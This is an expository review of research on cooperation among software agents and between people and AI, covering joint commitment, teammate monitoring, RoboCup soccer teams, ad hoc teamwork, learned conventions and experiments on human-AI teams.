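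The selfish group did worse than the group without a joint plan. An agent that had not noticed the problem itself carried on to the end of its task, because no other agent told it to stop. A joint plan without a duty to inform was therefore less useful here than informal sharing of information. But Jennings and Mamdani had switched off informal sharing in the selfish group, so its poor result is evidence for informing teammates in some way, not specifically for joint commitment. The responsible group also outperformed the implicit one, which is better evidence for joint commitment. Even so, measuring wasted effort favours a duty to inform, since it counts the work that a warning saves but not the resources used to send it.

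GRATE* also bears on Grosz's claim that designers can't add collaboration afterwards. Each of its agents has one part that does the electrical work and a separate layer that handles cooperation. Tambe, who agreed with Grosz, contrasted this with STEAM, which required changes to how agents represent their activities. He suggested that a separate layer might be adequate for looser cooperation, but that tighter integration suits teams whose joint goals are deeply nested and change often. This is plausible, but neither experiment compared the two designs on the same task. Most of STEAM is also a separate module, so it supports only a mild version of Grosz's claim, that the agent's design must leave room for teamwork but the rules of teamwork can be added later.

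### Detecting disagreement by watching teammates

A duty to inform helps only if someone notices the problem and the message gets through. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) examines what a team can do when either condition fails. In one mission it describes, three helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while the scout flew on. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the waypoint and continued with the scout. In another run, an attacker did not receive the scout's call to join it and stayed behind indefinitely. The agents detected neither failure because each assumed from its teammates' silence that all was well. People watching such runs usually noticed quickly that something was wrong.

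STEAM's message rule does not help with the broken sensor because, in good visibility, it leads pilots to assume everyone has seen the waypoint and to say nothing about it.

Kaminka and Tambe instead had agents infer from their teammates' behaviour which team plan each was following, and compare it with their own. When the attacker with the broken sensor sees the other attacker land, it can infer that its teammate has begun the waiting plan and so must believe the team has reached the waypoint. It can then accept this and land too, or raise the matter with its teammate.

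Behaviour is often ambiguous, however. A scout flying forward may still be on its way to the waypoint or already scouting beyond it. An attacker on the ground may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. An observer can handle this by assuming as much agreement as the behaviour allows. Kaminka and Tambe proved that this never produces a false alarm, provided that the observer always includes the true plan among the possible ones. If the team agrees, full agreement is one of the possible interpretations, so the observer won't choose one that implies a disagreement. But the observer may miss real disagreements. Assuming as much disagreement as possible catches every real disagreement but can raise false alarms.

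The test of both methods covered the eight possible combinations of pilots that might miss the waypoint. In six of these, the pilots end up following different plans. An attacker that assumed agreement detected four of the six and raised no false alarms. When it assumed disagreement, it detected all six but raised false alarms in the other two cases.

A single observer can't always avoid both kinds of error by judging how much agreement the behaviour suggests. If a teammate would behave exactly the same way under either of two plans, the observer sees the same thing whether or not they agree. A consistent rule therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

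The team can detect more disagreements if its members watch one another. The attacker missed two disagreements because the scout flies forward under both plans. But the scout knows its own plan and can see whether the attackers are flying or have landed, so it detects both. Kaminka and Tambe generalised this with the idea of a key agent, a member whose visible behaviour differs between two plans. If every pair of plans has a key agent, and all members watch the key agents and assume agreement, then at least one member will detect each disagreement and none will raise a false alarm. This result holds for teams whose members should all be following the same team plan. Designers can check in advance that every pair of plans has a key agent, and can require a message wherever two plans look the same from outside.

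Watching teammates reveals disagreement, but a team can fail without disagreeing. If the scout never finds the enemy, it will keep searching while the attackers keep waiting, and all three will be following the same plan. In preliminary results, Kaminka and Tambe found that at least 30% of reported failures involved a breakdown between team members, so the method may not help with many of the rest. The method is also better at detecting a problem than at explaining it. In one case, the scout detected that the attackers were not following its plan, but wrongly supposed that headquarters had ordered them to halt.

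Kaminka and Tambe also used recorded soccer games to measure how quickly players agreed. When one player switches to a new team plan, its subteam disagrees until the others follow or it switches back. They measured how long these disagreements lasted for the 1997 and 1998 versions of their team, playing the same opponent with and without messages. The times are in simulation steps, and a game has 6,000 steps.

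| Subteam | Average time to agree without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalies | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 | 6.8 |
| 1998 goalies | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| 1998 defenders | 13.0 | 4.0 |

Messages helped every subteam, but the 1998 players depended on them less than the 1997 players did. The 1997 team lost by an average of 3.38 goals with messages and 4.36 without, a statistically significant difference. The 1998 team lost by 1.53 with messages and 2.13 without, and that difference was not significant. Kaminka and Tambe attributed the change to the newer players' better knowledge of what was happening on the field, which let them choose the right plan without being told.

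Kaminka and Tambe concluded that a designer could remove messages from the 1998 team relatively safely if the messages used up precious resources. This goes a little too far, because the team did 0.6 goals worse per game without messages, and about 30 games in each condition may be too few to tell whether that difference is real. The 1998 goalies without messages also generally took longer to agree than the 1997 goalies with messages, so seeing the field better only partly made up for the lack of messages.

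## Competitions and test games: familiar and unfamiliar partners

RoboCup, an annual robot tournament first held in 1997, let teamwork researchers test their agents in soccer games against rivals' agents. In its simulation league, a program called the soccer server simulates the field, the ball and the bodies of 22 players. Each team supplies 11 agents, one per player. A player sees only part of the field, gets tired, and can act once every tenth of a second. All 22 players communicate over one unreliable, low-capacity channel, so they often miss messages, and opponents can listen in.

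Two teams at the first tournament coordinated in very different ways. ISIS, from the University of Southern California, used STEAM and kept over a third of its original rules. Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues give an example in *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts* from the players guarding the goal. While the ball is far away, they hold their positions and watch for it. If one of them sees it come close, STEAM's general rules make that player announce that the plan no longer applies, and they all switch to intercepting the ball and clearing it.

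The other team was CMUnited, from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) argued that soccer players have no time to negotiate over an unreliable channel during a match. But they can talk freely before it, so CMUnited's players settled as much as possible in advance through what Stone and Veloso called a locker-room agreement.

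The agreement defines several formations, each with a role for every player, and the conditions for switching between them. CMUnited normally played 4-4-2 (four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards). It changed to 8-2-0 if it was winning near the end and to 3-3-4 if it was losing. Since all the players can follow the clock and the score, they can usually change together without a message. The agreement also contains set-plays for situations such as corner kicks. Each player works out which assignment of players to positions requires the least movement. They all use the same rule, so they reach the same answer if they agree on the formation.

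Players sometimes disagree about the formation because one of them has missed a cue. Every message therefore includes the sender's formation and the time the team adopted it, and a player who hears of a more recent change adopts it. In one test, the goalkeeper announced each change once, from the far end of the field. Fewer than half of the teammates heard it directly, but the whole team changed in 3.4 seconds on average, and in almost 24 seconds at the slowest. Stone and Veloso designed the players to cope with such lapses. For example, a player who asks where a teammate is and gets no reply passes based on its best guess.

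Stone and Veloso wanted to show that team actions fixed in advance can be flexible, although Tambe had argued otherwise. They played versions of CMUnited against a team with the same individual skills but rigid positions and no set-plays. Each version played 38 games.

| Version of CMUnited | Won | Lost | Goals per game, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 4.13, 2.29 |
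| Set-plays only | 28 | 5 | 4.92, 2.84 |
| Both | 34 | 1 | 5.87, 2.16 |

Flexible positions alone gave a team an advantage of 1.84 goals per game, and set-plays alone gave 2.08. Together they gave 3.71, almost the sum of the two, so neither made the other redundant. Because the players were otherwise identical, these differences come from how the team was organised. But neither side negotiated during play, so the experiment doesn't show whether a locker-room agreement works better than STEAM.

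### Why winning matches is weak evidence

CMUnited reached the semi-finals of RoboCup-97 and finished fourth of 29 teams. Stone and Veloso give its total score as 67–9 over six games, but their list of results has seven games totalling 62–14. They did not offer these results as scientific validation.

AT-Humboldt, the eventual champion, beat CMUnited 6–0 in the semi-final. Its success depended heavily on a gap in the simulator's rules. The soccer server had no maximum ball speed, so AT-Humboldt's players could kick the ball around themselves to build up speed and then take shots that were impossible to stop. The organisers changed this immediately after the competition.

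Carnegie Mellon also entered FCMellon, a copy of CMUnited without the flexible teamwork. CMUnited beat it 6–0, as we would expect from the experiments. But FCMellon had already won its first four games by a combined 49–4. Good individual players hardly needed sophisticated teamwork to beat many of the teams.

ISIS then beat CMUnited 2–1 in overtime to take third place. Tambe and colleagues later played about 30 more games between the two teams. ISIS won by an average of 3.27 goals when its players could send messages, and by 1.73 when they could not. The joint-commitment rules it used from STEAM work only through messages, so over half of its advantage came from something else.

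ISIS's 1998 players saw the game better than its 1997 players, so they depended less on messages. The 1997 players had relied on a teammate at a known spot, such as the goal, to tell them that the ball was far away. The 1998 players beat the same opponent by an average of 4.04 goals with messages and 3.91 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Tambe and colleagues had also expected a neater division of labour to help the 1998 team, but it brought no clear improvement. In 1997, the players' areas overlapped and several would chase the same ball. Players that were tired or lost sight of it fell behind, and the first to reach it kicked it. The 1998 players had separate areas, which saved energy, but a tired player still had to cover its area alone.

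### Joining a team of strangers

ISIS and CMUnited each had one group of programmers who wrote all the team's players. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, asked what an agent should do when other programmers wrote its teammates. They imagined a cyclist injured in a foreign park. The strangers who run over all want to help, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and may not share a language. Similarly, rescue robots from several countries might meet for the first time at an earthquake site.

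They challenged researchers to build an agent that can work well with unknown teammates, provided that all of them are able to contribute to the task. They also proposed a way to compare two candidates for this role:

1. Draw a task and a competent team at random from a pool.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the vacant place and record the team's score.
4. Do the same with the second candidate, using the same task and teammates.
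5. Repeat many times and compare the total scores.

This procedure measures a single agent's contribution, which a match between two complete teams can't do. However, the result applies only to the chosen tasks and pool, and the procedure assumes that everyone wants the same outcome.

A good teammate may have to accept a worse result now so that a partner does better later. Stone and Kraus studied this in a game where a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine and add up their winnings. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average. The learner doesn't, and it can't use the best arm. It always chooses the available arm with the highest average so far.

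Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 9. Arm A gives 10 three times in four and otherwise 2, so it averages 8, and arm B always gives 5. The learner has seen A pulled once, for a reward of 2, so it now prefers B. Each agent has one turn left. If the teacher pulls the best arm, the two agents get 9 + 5 = 14 in total. If the teacher pulls A instead, it gets 8 on average. Three times in four, A gives 10, which raises the learner's observed average for A to 6, and the learner switches to A. The expected total from pulling A is 8 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 15.25, so the teacher should pull A, even though it would never do so if it were playing alone.

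In this game the teacher knows how its partner behaves. An agent that doesn't know this can use a method that *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) calls type-based reasoning. The agent starts with a list of possible partner types and a probability for each. After each action it observes, it raises the probability of the types that predicted the action well, then uses the updated probabilities to plan its own actions.

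For example, a soccer agent may think it equally likely that a new teammate is a "chaser", who runs for the ball 90% of the time, or a "holder", who does so 30% of the time. When the teammate runs for the ball, the probability that it is a chaser rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If it does so again, the probability rises to 90%. Suppose the agent's two options have these values to the team:

| | Teammate is a chaser | Teammate is a holder |
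|---|---|---|
| **Leave the ball to the teammate** | 2 | −6 |
| **Go for the ball** | 1 | 2 |

After one run, the agent should still go for the ball, even though the teammate is probably a chaser and the best response to a chaser is to leave it. Going for the ball is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 on average, while leaving it is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. After the second run, leaving it is worth 1.2 and going for it 1.1, so the agent should leave it. *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination*, the version of this method in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), chooses the action with the best average result over all the types instead of responding only to the most likely one.

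The designer has to supply the list of teammate types, and a teammate's true type may not be on it. For example, a teammate that runs for the ball only when its team is losing would look like a chaser in one match and a holder in the next.

### Drop-in soccer

In 2013, RoboCup began holding drop-in contests, in which teams consist of players from different laboratories. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes contests in two simulation leagues and one league for real robots. The organisers scored each simulated player by the average goal difference of the teams it played in.

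The nine entrants in the two-dimensional simulation league played only seven games. MacAlpine and colleagues later ran 4,200 more games with the entrants' released programs, five for each of the 840 possible line-ups. AUTMasterminds, which had come last in the contest, finished third in this larger set. The change in ranking shows that a few games are not enough to rank entrants reliably, and a great advantage of simulation is that researchers can run thousands.

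Entrants that were good at normal soccer also tended to be good drop-in players, but WrightEagle was an exception. Its complete team was the strongest of the nine and beat MacAlpine and colleagues' own team by an average of 6.5 goals. In the 4,200 drop-in games, its player finished last, with an average goal difference of −6.2.

MacAlpine and colleagues also tested whether adapting to teammates helped. Their player's average goal difference was 1.66 when it took roles that nobody nearby was filling, as it normally did, and 1.47 when its role was fixed. The standard error of each figure was about 0.15, so this difference could easily be due to chance. In the three-dimensional league, their player did much better, at 1.37 instead of 0.78, when it only dribbled and never kicked the ball. They suggested that it was more skilled than most of its teammates, so a pass was likely to make things worse.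 A high score in such a contest therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an ability to cooperate, since keeping the ball from weak teammates may be the best way to win.

The contest for real robots therefore used human judges as well as goals to score entrants. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) reports on the contests from 2013 to 2015, in which all entrants used the same model of humanoid robot. The correlation between an entrant's rank in the drop-in contest and in the main competition was only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The winner of the main competition in 2015 came ninth in that year's drop-in contest.

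Many entrants did not trust their teammates' messages. They had some reason not to, since Genter and colleagues thought it likely that several robots in 2014 used the standard message format incorrectly. Such a robot could communicate well with its usual teammates, which made the same mistakes, but not with unfamiliar ones. Some successful entrants ignored messages or tried to estimate which teammates were reliable. In 2015, the fifth-place entrant used no messages and just looked for the ball and kicked it.

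In 2014 and 2015, the five best drop-in players also played as a team against that year's main champion. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of them often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggested that these players had learned to be wary of teammates and could not adjust to better ones. The 2015 loss is only one game, but it illustrates a weakness of ranking players by how they perform with poor partners.

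### Private conventions in Hanabi and Overcooked

Agents that learn to cooperate by practising together can systematically develop private conventions like the one the robots with faulty messages had by accident. Researchers have studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players must build a sequence of cards in each of five colours, using a limited supply of hints to tell one another about the colours or numbers of their cards.

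A common way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it plays many games with copies of itself and adjusts its behaviour to raise the joint score. The copies might come to use a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card", which works well because both follow the same convention. But another agent, trained separately, might use blue for this. If all five colours are equally likely to take on this meaning, two separately trained agents will agree only one time in five. Each may still get excellent scores with its own copies, so those scores can't be used to predict that it will fail with a stranger.

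One remedy, called other-play, shuffles the names of the colours between the partners during training. One agent's "red" may then appear to the other as any of the five colours, so a convention that gives red a special meaning no longer works. The agents have to rely on conventions that don't depend on arbitrary labels, such as hinting at a card that its owner can play now. However, the designer must know in advance which labels are interchangeable, and the method does not remove conventions that arise in other ways.

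In the video game Overcooked, players prepare and deliver meals together in a cramped kitchen, and their conventions can be about movement instead of hints. Two agents trained together might always walk clockwise around a counter. If one of them then works with an agent that walks anticlockwise, they will block each other in the narrow passage. Designers can train an agent with many different partners, including agents from separate training runs and earlier, less skilled versions of them, so that it has to notice which way its partner is going. As with a list of types, this prepares the agent only for partners that resemble those it trained with. Both remedies date from the early 2020s and concern agents that learn one game from scratch.

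### Language models in a shared maze

Language-model agents share a language from the start and don't have to learn each game from scratch, so we might expect them to do better with strangers. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate in any way they liked. They scored 1 if they reached the goal, and 0.75 if the shortest path was eight steps and they stopped two steps short.

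Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, and many still could when one agent received both half-maps. Nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Even copies of the same model, using the same language, did not always share conventions. In one conversation, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while its copy read them as column and row. The mistake was not immediately obvious because the start and the goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are the same in either order.

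When two different models worked together, their score depended on which one sent the first message. The weaker gpt-4.1-mini and the stronger o3 averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 began, it explained its coordinates and asked for the information it lacked. When it went second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of gpt-4.1-mini took over, and this alone improved the result substantially. Bringing in o3 helped less the longer two weak models had already been talking.

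Davidson and colleagues quote Grosz's claim that designers can't patch on the ability to collaborate. Their main result supports part of this claim, since models that were good at solving mazes alone were not equally good at solving them together. But one clear opening message recovered much of the loss without retraining, which suggests that designers can add some of the missing ability later. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have a smaller gap.

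Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the gap is wider in real work, which is more complex than a maze. They did not test this, and the gap could be narrower in some jobs. Two agents writing software, for instance, can run the program to check whether they have misunderstood each other, while the agents in the maze could rely only on what they told each other. The maze also leaves out conflicting interests. Davidson and colleagues contrast it with negotiation, where agents often have reason to withhold information or deceive.

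## Experiments with people and agents on one team

Two copies of one language model can fail to share conventions, and a person and a machine start with even less in common. People often guess what a teammate is thinking by asking what they would think themselves. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that this guess is usually poor when the teammate is a machine. Designers therefore have to give people other ways of knowing what an artificial teammate is doing and will do next.

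Klein and colleagues started from how people work together. Each person enters a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, put some short-term aims aside for the team and clear up misunderstandings. Anyone who means to drop out has to signal it. For example, a driver who breaks the rules of the road to rush someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car is no longer predictable. Joint commitment creates a similar duty, but people also have to keep renewing the compact, for instance by showing that they are paying attention.

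From this, Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges. An artificial teammate should:

1. enter into a Basic Compact, and signal when it can't or won't do its part;
2. keep track of what its teammates intend and whether they are in trouble;
3. be predictable, and predict what its teammates will do;
4. take direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret its teammates' signals;
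7. negotiate about goals when the situation changes;
8. plan together with others and treat plans as tentative;
9. help direct the team's attention to what matters;
10. help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

Some of these conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's way of working becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. An agent that announced everything would make its status obvious but important news hard to notice.

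Automation can hide a growing problem from the people working with it. If ice on an aircraft's wings makes the lift uneven, for example, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can do, the crew have to take over late and unprepared. According to Klein and colleagues, this kind of problem has contributed to several accidents and incidents. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off either too early or too late. A good human co-pilot would mention the trouble while it was still growing.

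### Designing for mutual dependence

An engineer can't build a robot from an instruction such as "be predictable". *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method for turning such advice into specifications, based on how team members depend on one another. Some dependence is "hard", as when a robot can't recognise a hose and needs someone to point it out. Other dependence is "soft", meaning that members could manage alone but do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Meeting one need can also create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

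The designer lists the steps of a task, what each step requires, and how reliably each member can do it or help with it. Where one member could help another, the designer works out what they must be able to observe and predict about each other, and how they can direct each other.

Johnson and colleagues used this method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. A remote operator and a simulated humanoid robot had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and attach a hose to a spigot. At first the team tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't always position its hand correctly and had no way to check its grip. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement before the robot made it, but if something was wrong, the operator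 could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39 in a contest for which 26 teams had qualified. As in robot soccer, the score alone doesn't show why the team won, but the records of the five hose runs are more informative. Of the 50 recorded scripts the operator used, only half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five runs would have failed if the operator couldn't also move individual joints. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint control that those three runs needed.

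A person and an agent can also keep each other informed by talking. Collagen, which Charles Rich and Candace Sidner developed in the late 1990s, made a software agent one of the partners in a SharedPlans dialogue. The agent and the user shared a screen, and each could operate the program, see what the other did and send messages. Collagen recorded their plan so far and the goals they were discussing, and interpreted each message or click as a contribution to the plan or those goals.

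One of its early applications was planning air travel. Suppose a user has chosen a route and asks what to do next. The agent checks its recipe for booking a trip, finds that the dates are missing, and suggests choosing them. If the user picks an airline instead, the agent infers that she has moved to another step and doesn't repeat its suggestion. If no flight meets all her conditions, it can propose dropping one. The agent relies on recipes that a programmer wrote beforehand, so it can't help with a task that has no recipe.

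### Synthetic pilots in drone crews

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes research from 2011 to 2016 on crews of three who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. They communicate by text chat. A crew starts each mission, which lasts up to 40 minutes, with 1,000 points and loses points for things such as missed targets and time spent in a state of alarm.

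One experiment tested what people do when they believe a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues told ten crews that their pilot was synthetic and ten that the pilot was a person at another location, though all the pilots were people. The two groups scored almost the same, with averages of 256 and 259. Crews told that their pilot was synthetic made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other group, and most came from the navigator and photographer. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want more control over a machine, but the difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

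An earlier paper, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), reported a preliminary observation that crews ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages. But in the final figures, crews that believed the pilot was synthetic sent about 109 messages per mission and the others about 102, again not a significant difference. The clearest effect was that navigators and photographers who believed the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a team member and were keener to work with it again. When asked afterwards, though, 90% of them said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human. Because the question was leading, we can't tell how many had really believed the story.

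Cooke and colleagues then used an actual program as the pilot. It used ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, which compared three kinds of pilot across 30 crews. The navigators and photographers in every crew were inexperienced people. One kind of pilot was an expert, an experimenter who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments.

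| Pilot | Average crew score | Over the five missions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 398 | Improved |
| Synthetic | 293 | Declined |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | No significant change |

The expert's crews did significantly better than both of the others. The synthetic pilot's crews did not differ significantly on that measure from those with an inexperienced human pilot, but they processed each target less efficiently, and the synthetic pilot's own score was the lowest of the three pilots. Its crews also asked for information more than they volunteered it, whereas crews in the earlier experiment increasingly reported their own status as they gained experience.

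The averages may also overstate how well the program did. In four missions it stopped responding even though its teammates were communicating properly, and Cooke and colleagues replaced those scores with statistical estimates. They had also given people a template for writing to the program, because it couldn't understand the full range of ordinary messages.

In 120 test runs with simple artificial partners, the program averaged 889 points as a pilot, above the human average of 767, but with real people it did worse than beginners. So tests with artificial partners were a poor guide to how it would do in a human crew.

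The expert's crews did much better than the others, which shows how much one member can improve a team, but not exactly how. The expert passed on information at the right time, which is what the experiment was meant to vary, but was also the best at flying the drone. Testing an equally skilled pilot without a script would have separated the effect of timing from that of skill.

Testing with artificial partners causes the same problem in games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues paired people with learned agents in Overcooked, the cooking game in which agents develop private habits of movement. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but agents that had trained with a model of a human player, fitted to recordings of people playing together, generally scored higher with real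 people. An agent for human teams should therefore train with something that resembles people, including their mistakes.

These results predate language models that are capable general-purpose partners. An agent built on a current model doesn't need a template for ordinary English, but that doesn't mean it will volunteer the right information at the right time.

### Making advertisements with an AI agent

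Many experiments on language models at work have tested a chatbot that answers a person's questions and leaves the person to decide what to do with the answers. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which such a tool cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. We can infer little from such results about an agent that acts on the shared work without waiting for a request.

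Ju and Aral built a workspace in which two partners could chat and edit the same advertisement. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work either with another person or with an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the current text and image, the chat and a record of its earlier actions. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to act or wait. It could write messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent.

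People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements for a person with an agent and 3.8 for each person in a human pair, or between seven and eight per pair. The agent therefore added less to the team's output than a second person did, though an employer would have to pay that second person. Ju and Aral describe the agent as a partial substitute for a human collaborator.

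Ju and Aral also recruited 1,168 people to rate the advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7. Advertisements from human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than those from human-only teams, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The texts from human-AI teams also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral relate the uneven quality to a "jagged frontier", meaning that AI improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. They suggest that two people can discuss pictures until they find one they both like, which is harder with a partner that judges pictures poorly.

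Ju and Aral then tested about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or how long people then spent reading the report. Advertisements with text rated one point higher got about 3.5% more clicks per appearance, but the agent raised the text rating by only a third of a point, which would mean about 1% more clicks. The average advertisement got roughly one click per 700 appearances, so the practical benefit was very small.

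The agent changed how people worked much more than it changed the results. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The agents did 58% of the text work, while the average for each person in a human pair is 50% by definition. People gave the agent more to do once they had seen it do well. In the minutes around a compliment on its work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, which did not happen in human pairs.

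Ju and Aral also sorted the messages by content. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages submitted more advertisements. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a person who sent only such messages would submit about four more advertisements than a person who sent none. For people with an AI partner, the estimate was about half an advertisement fewer. A higher share of messages about the task was associated with better text and images in human-AI teams, but with worse text and images in human pairs.

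These are associations, because people chose how to communicate. Someone who understood the task well might both write focused instructions and produce better advertisements. Ju and Aral's claim that task-oriented communication "produced higher productivity" is therefore too strong. The association is also small: in human-AI teams, moving from no task-oriented messages to only task-oriented messages is associated with just half an advertisement more. The results still give a reason to doubt that the habits of good human teams transfer to work with an agent. An experiment that assigned people a communication style could settle whether they do.

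Mistaken beliefs about partners further complicate the comparison. Only 57.4% of people with a human partner identified their partner correctly, compared with 94.5% of those with an AI partner. Ju and Aral counted the undecided as believing that their partner was an AI. Some people in human pairs may therefore have treated each other partly as machines. Ju and Aral also excluded 83 human sessions in which one partner had quit or timed out. This makes the comparison of teamwork cleaner, but it leaves out a practical advantage of agents, which don't quit out of boredom.

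The experiment took place in October 2024 and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer agents may well judge images better, so the pattern of strengths could have changed. The experiment also lasted 40 minutes and involved strangers, so it doesn't capture the trust and shared habits that long-standing human teams can build.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't measure how much the agent added. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) includes that comparison, but for a chatbot that gave advice and took no action of its own. Employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without the chatbot. People who worked alone with it did about as well as pairs who worked without it, so even this chatbot could replace some of what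 a human colleague contributes.

Comparing teams of people and AI only with people alone doesn't show whether the AI would do better by itself. Ju and Aral cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

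An invented example shows how both can be true. A doctor and a program each examine the same 100 scans and say whether the patient is ill. Both are right on 70 scans and wrong on five. They disagree on the remaining 25, where the program is right on 20 and the doctor on five. Alone, the doctor gets 75 right and the program 90.

Now the doctor sees the program's answer and makes the final decision. Suppose she can't tell when the program is right and follows it in 60% of their disagreements. She then gets 12 of the 20 cases where it is right and 2 of the 5 where she is. Adding the 70 cases they both get right makes 84, which is better than her 75 alone but worse than the program's 90. If she judged every disagreement correctly, she would get 95. To beat the program, she has to settle more than 20 of the 25 disagreements correctly, so she needs to know when to trust it as well as how to read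 scans.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. They suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on their own judgement. Combinations also did relatively well at creating something, such as a text, and lost most clearly when making decisions. The finding about creation is less certain because far fewer experiments tested it.

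The relevant comparison depends on the options available. A hospital that must have a doctor decide should ask whether the program helps the doctor, and one that could let the program decide some cases should also ask whether the doctor helps the program. As AI systems improve, they will more often outperform the people they work with, and the meta-analysis suggests that adding a person will then more often reduce accuracy. People may still be needed for other reasons, such as consent or accountability.

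Most of these experiments tested advice, with a person making the final choice, so the result may not apply to an agent that does part of the work itself. We can't check this with Ju and Aral's experiment, because it had neither people alone nor agents alone. A suitable experiment would add both groups and let the teams divide the work as they wished. Dividing the work could avoid the doctor's problem, since a person who handles the images and an agent that handles the text don't need to settle a disagreement about every item. But it would help only if they knew which parts each did better.

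### Is "teammate" the right word?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for years that a program isn't a teammate. He thinks designers should build powerful tools that people control, and people should remain responsible for what the tools do. Only a person or an organisation can answer for a mistake, compensate a victim or lose a licence. Calling a program a teammate suggests that it shares the responsibility, which may help a company avoid blame for a product it chose to sell. It may also leave an operator to take the blame for decisions they had little chance to check.

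A second objection is that engineers who try to imitate a human colleague may neglect what machines do differently and better. The robot operator's virtual arm, for example, is unlike anything one person offers another. According to Klein and colleagues, Charles Billings and David Woods argued that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, and that this will always make human-agent teams hard to design. Ju and Aral's results on messages fit this objection, since friendly conversation went with higher output in human pairs but not when one partner was an agent.

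The best argument for the word "teammate" is also about design. Unlike a hammer, an autopilot or an agent that edits a shared document acts while its user is looking elsewhere. Someone who works with such a system needs to know what it is doing, why, and when it is about to reach its limits. Designers who think of it as a tool may try to make it unobtrusive, and an unobtrusive autopilot can leave a crew unaware of ice on the wings. Thinking of it as a teammate leads designers to ask what it should report and how someone can correct it. Johnson and colleagues made their robot more reliable by letting the operator take part in a step they had been trying to make it complete alone.

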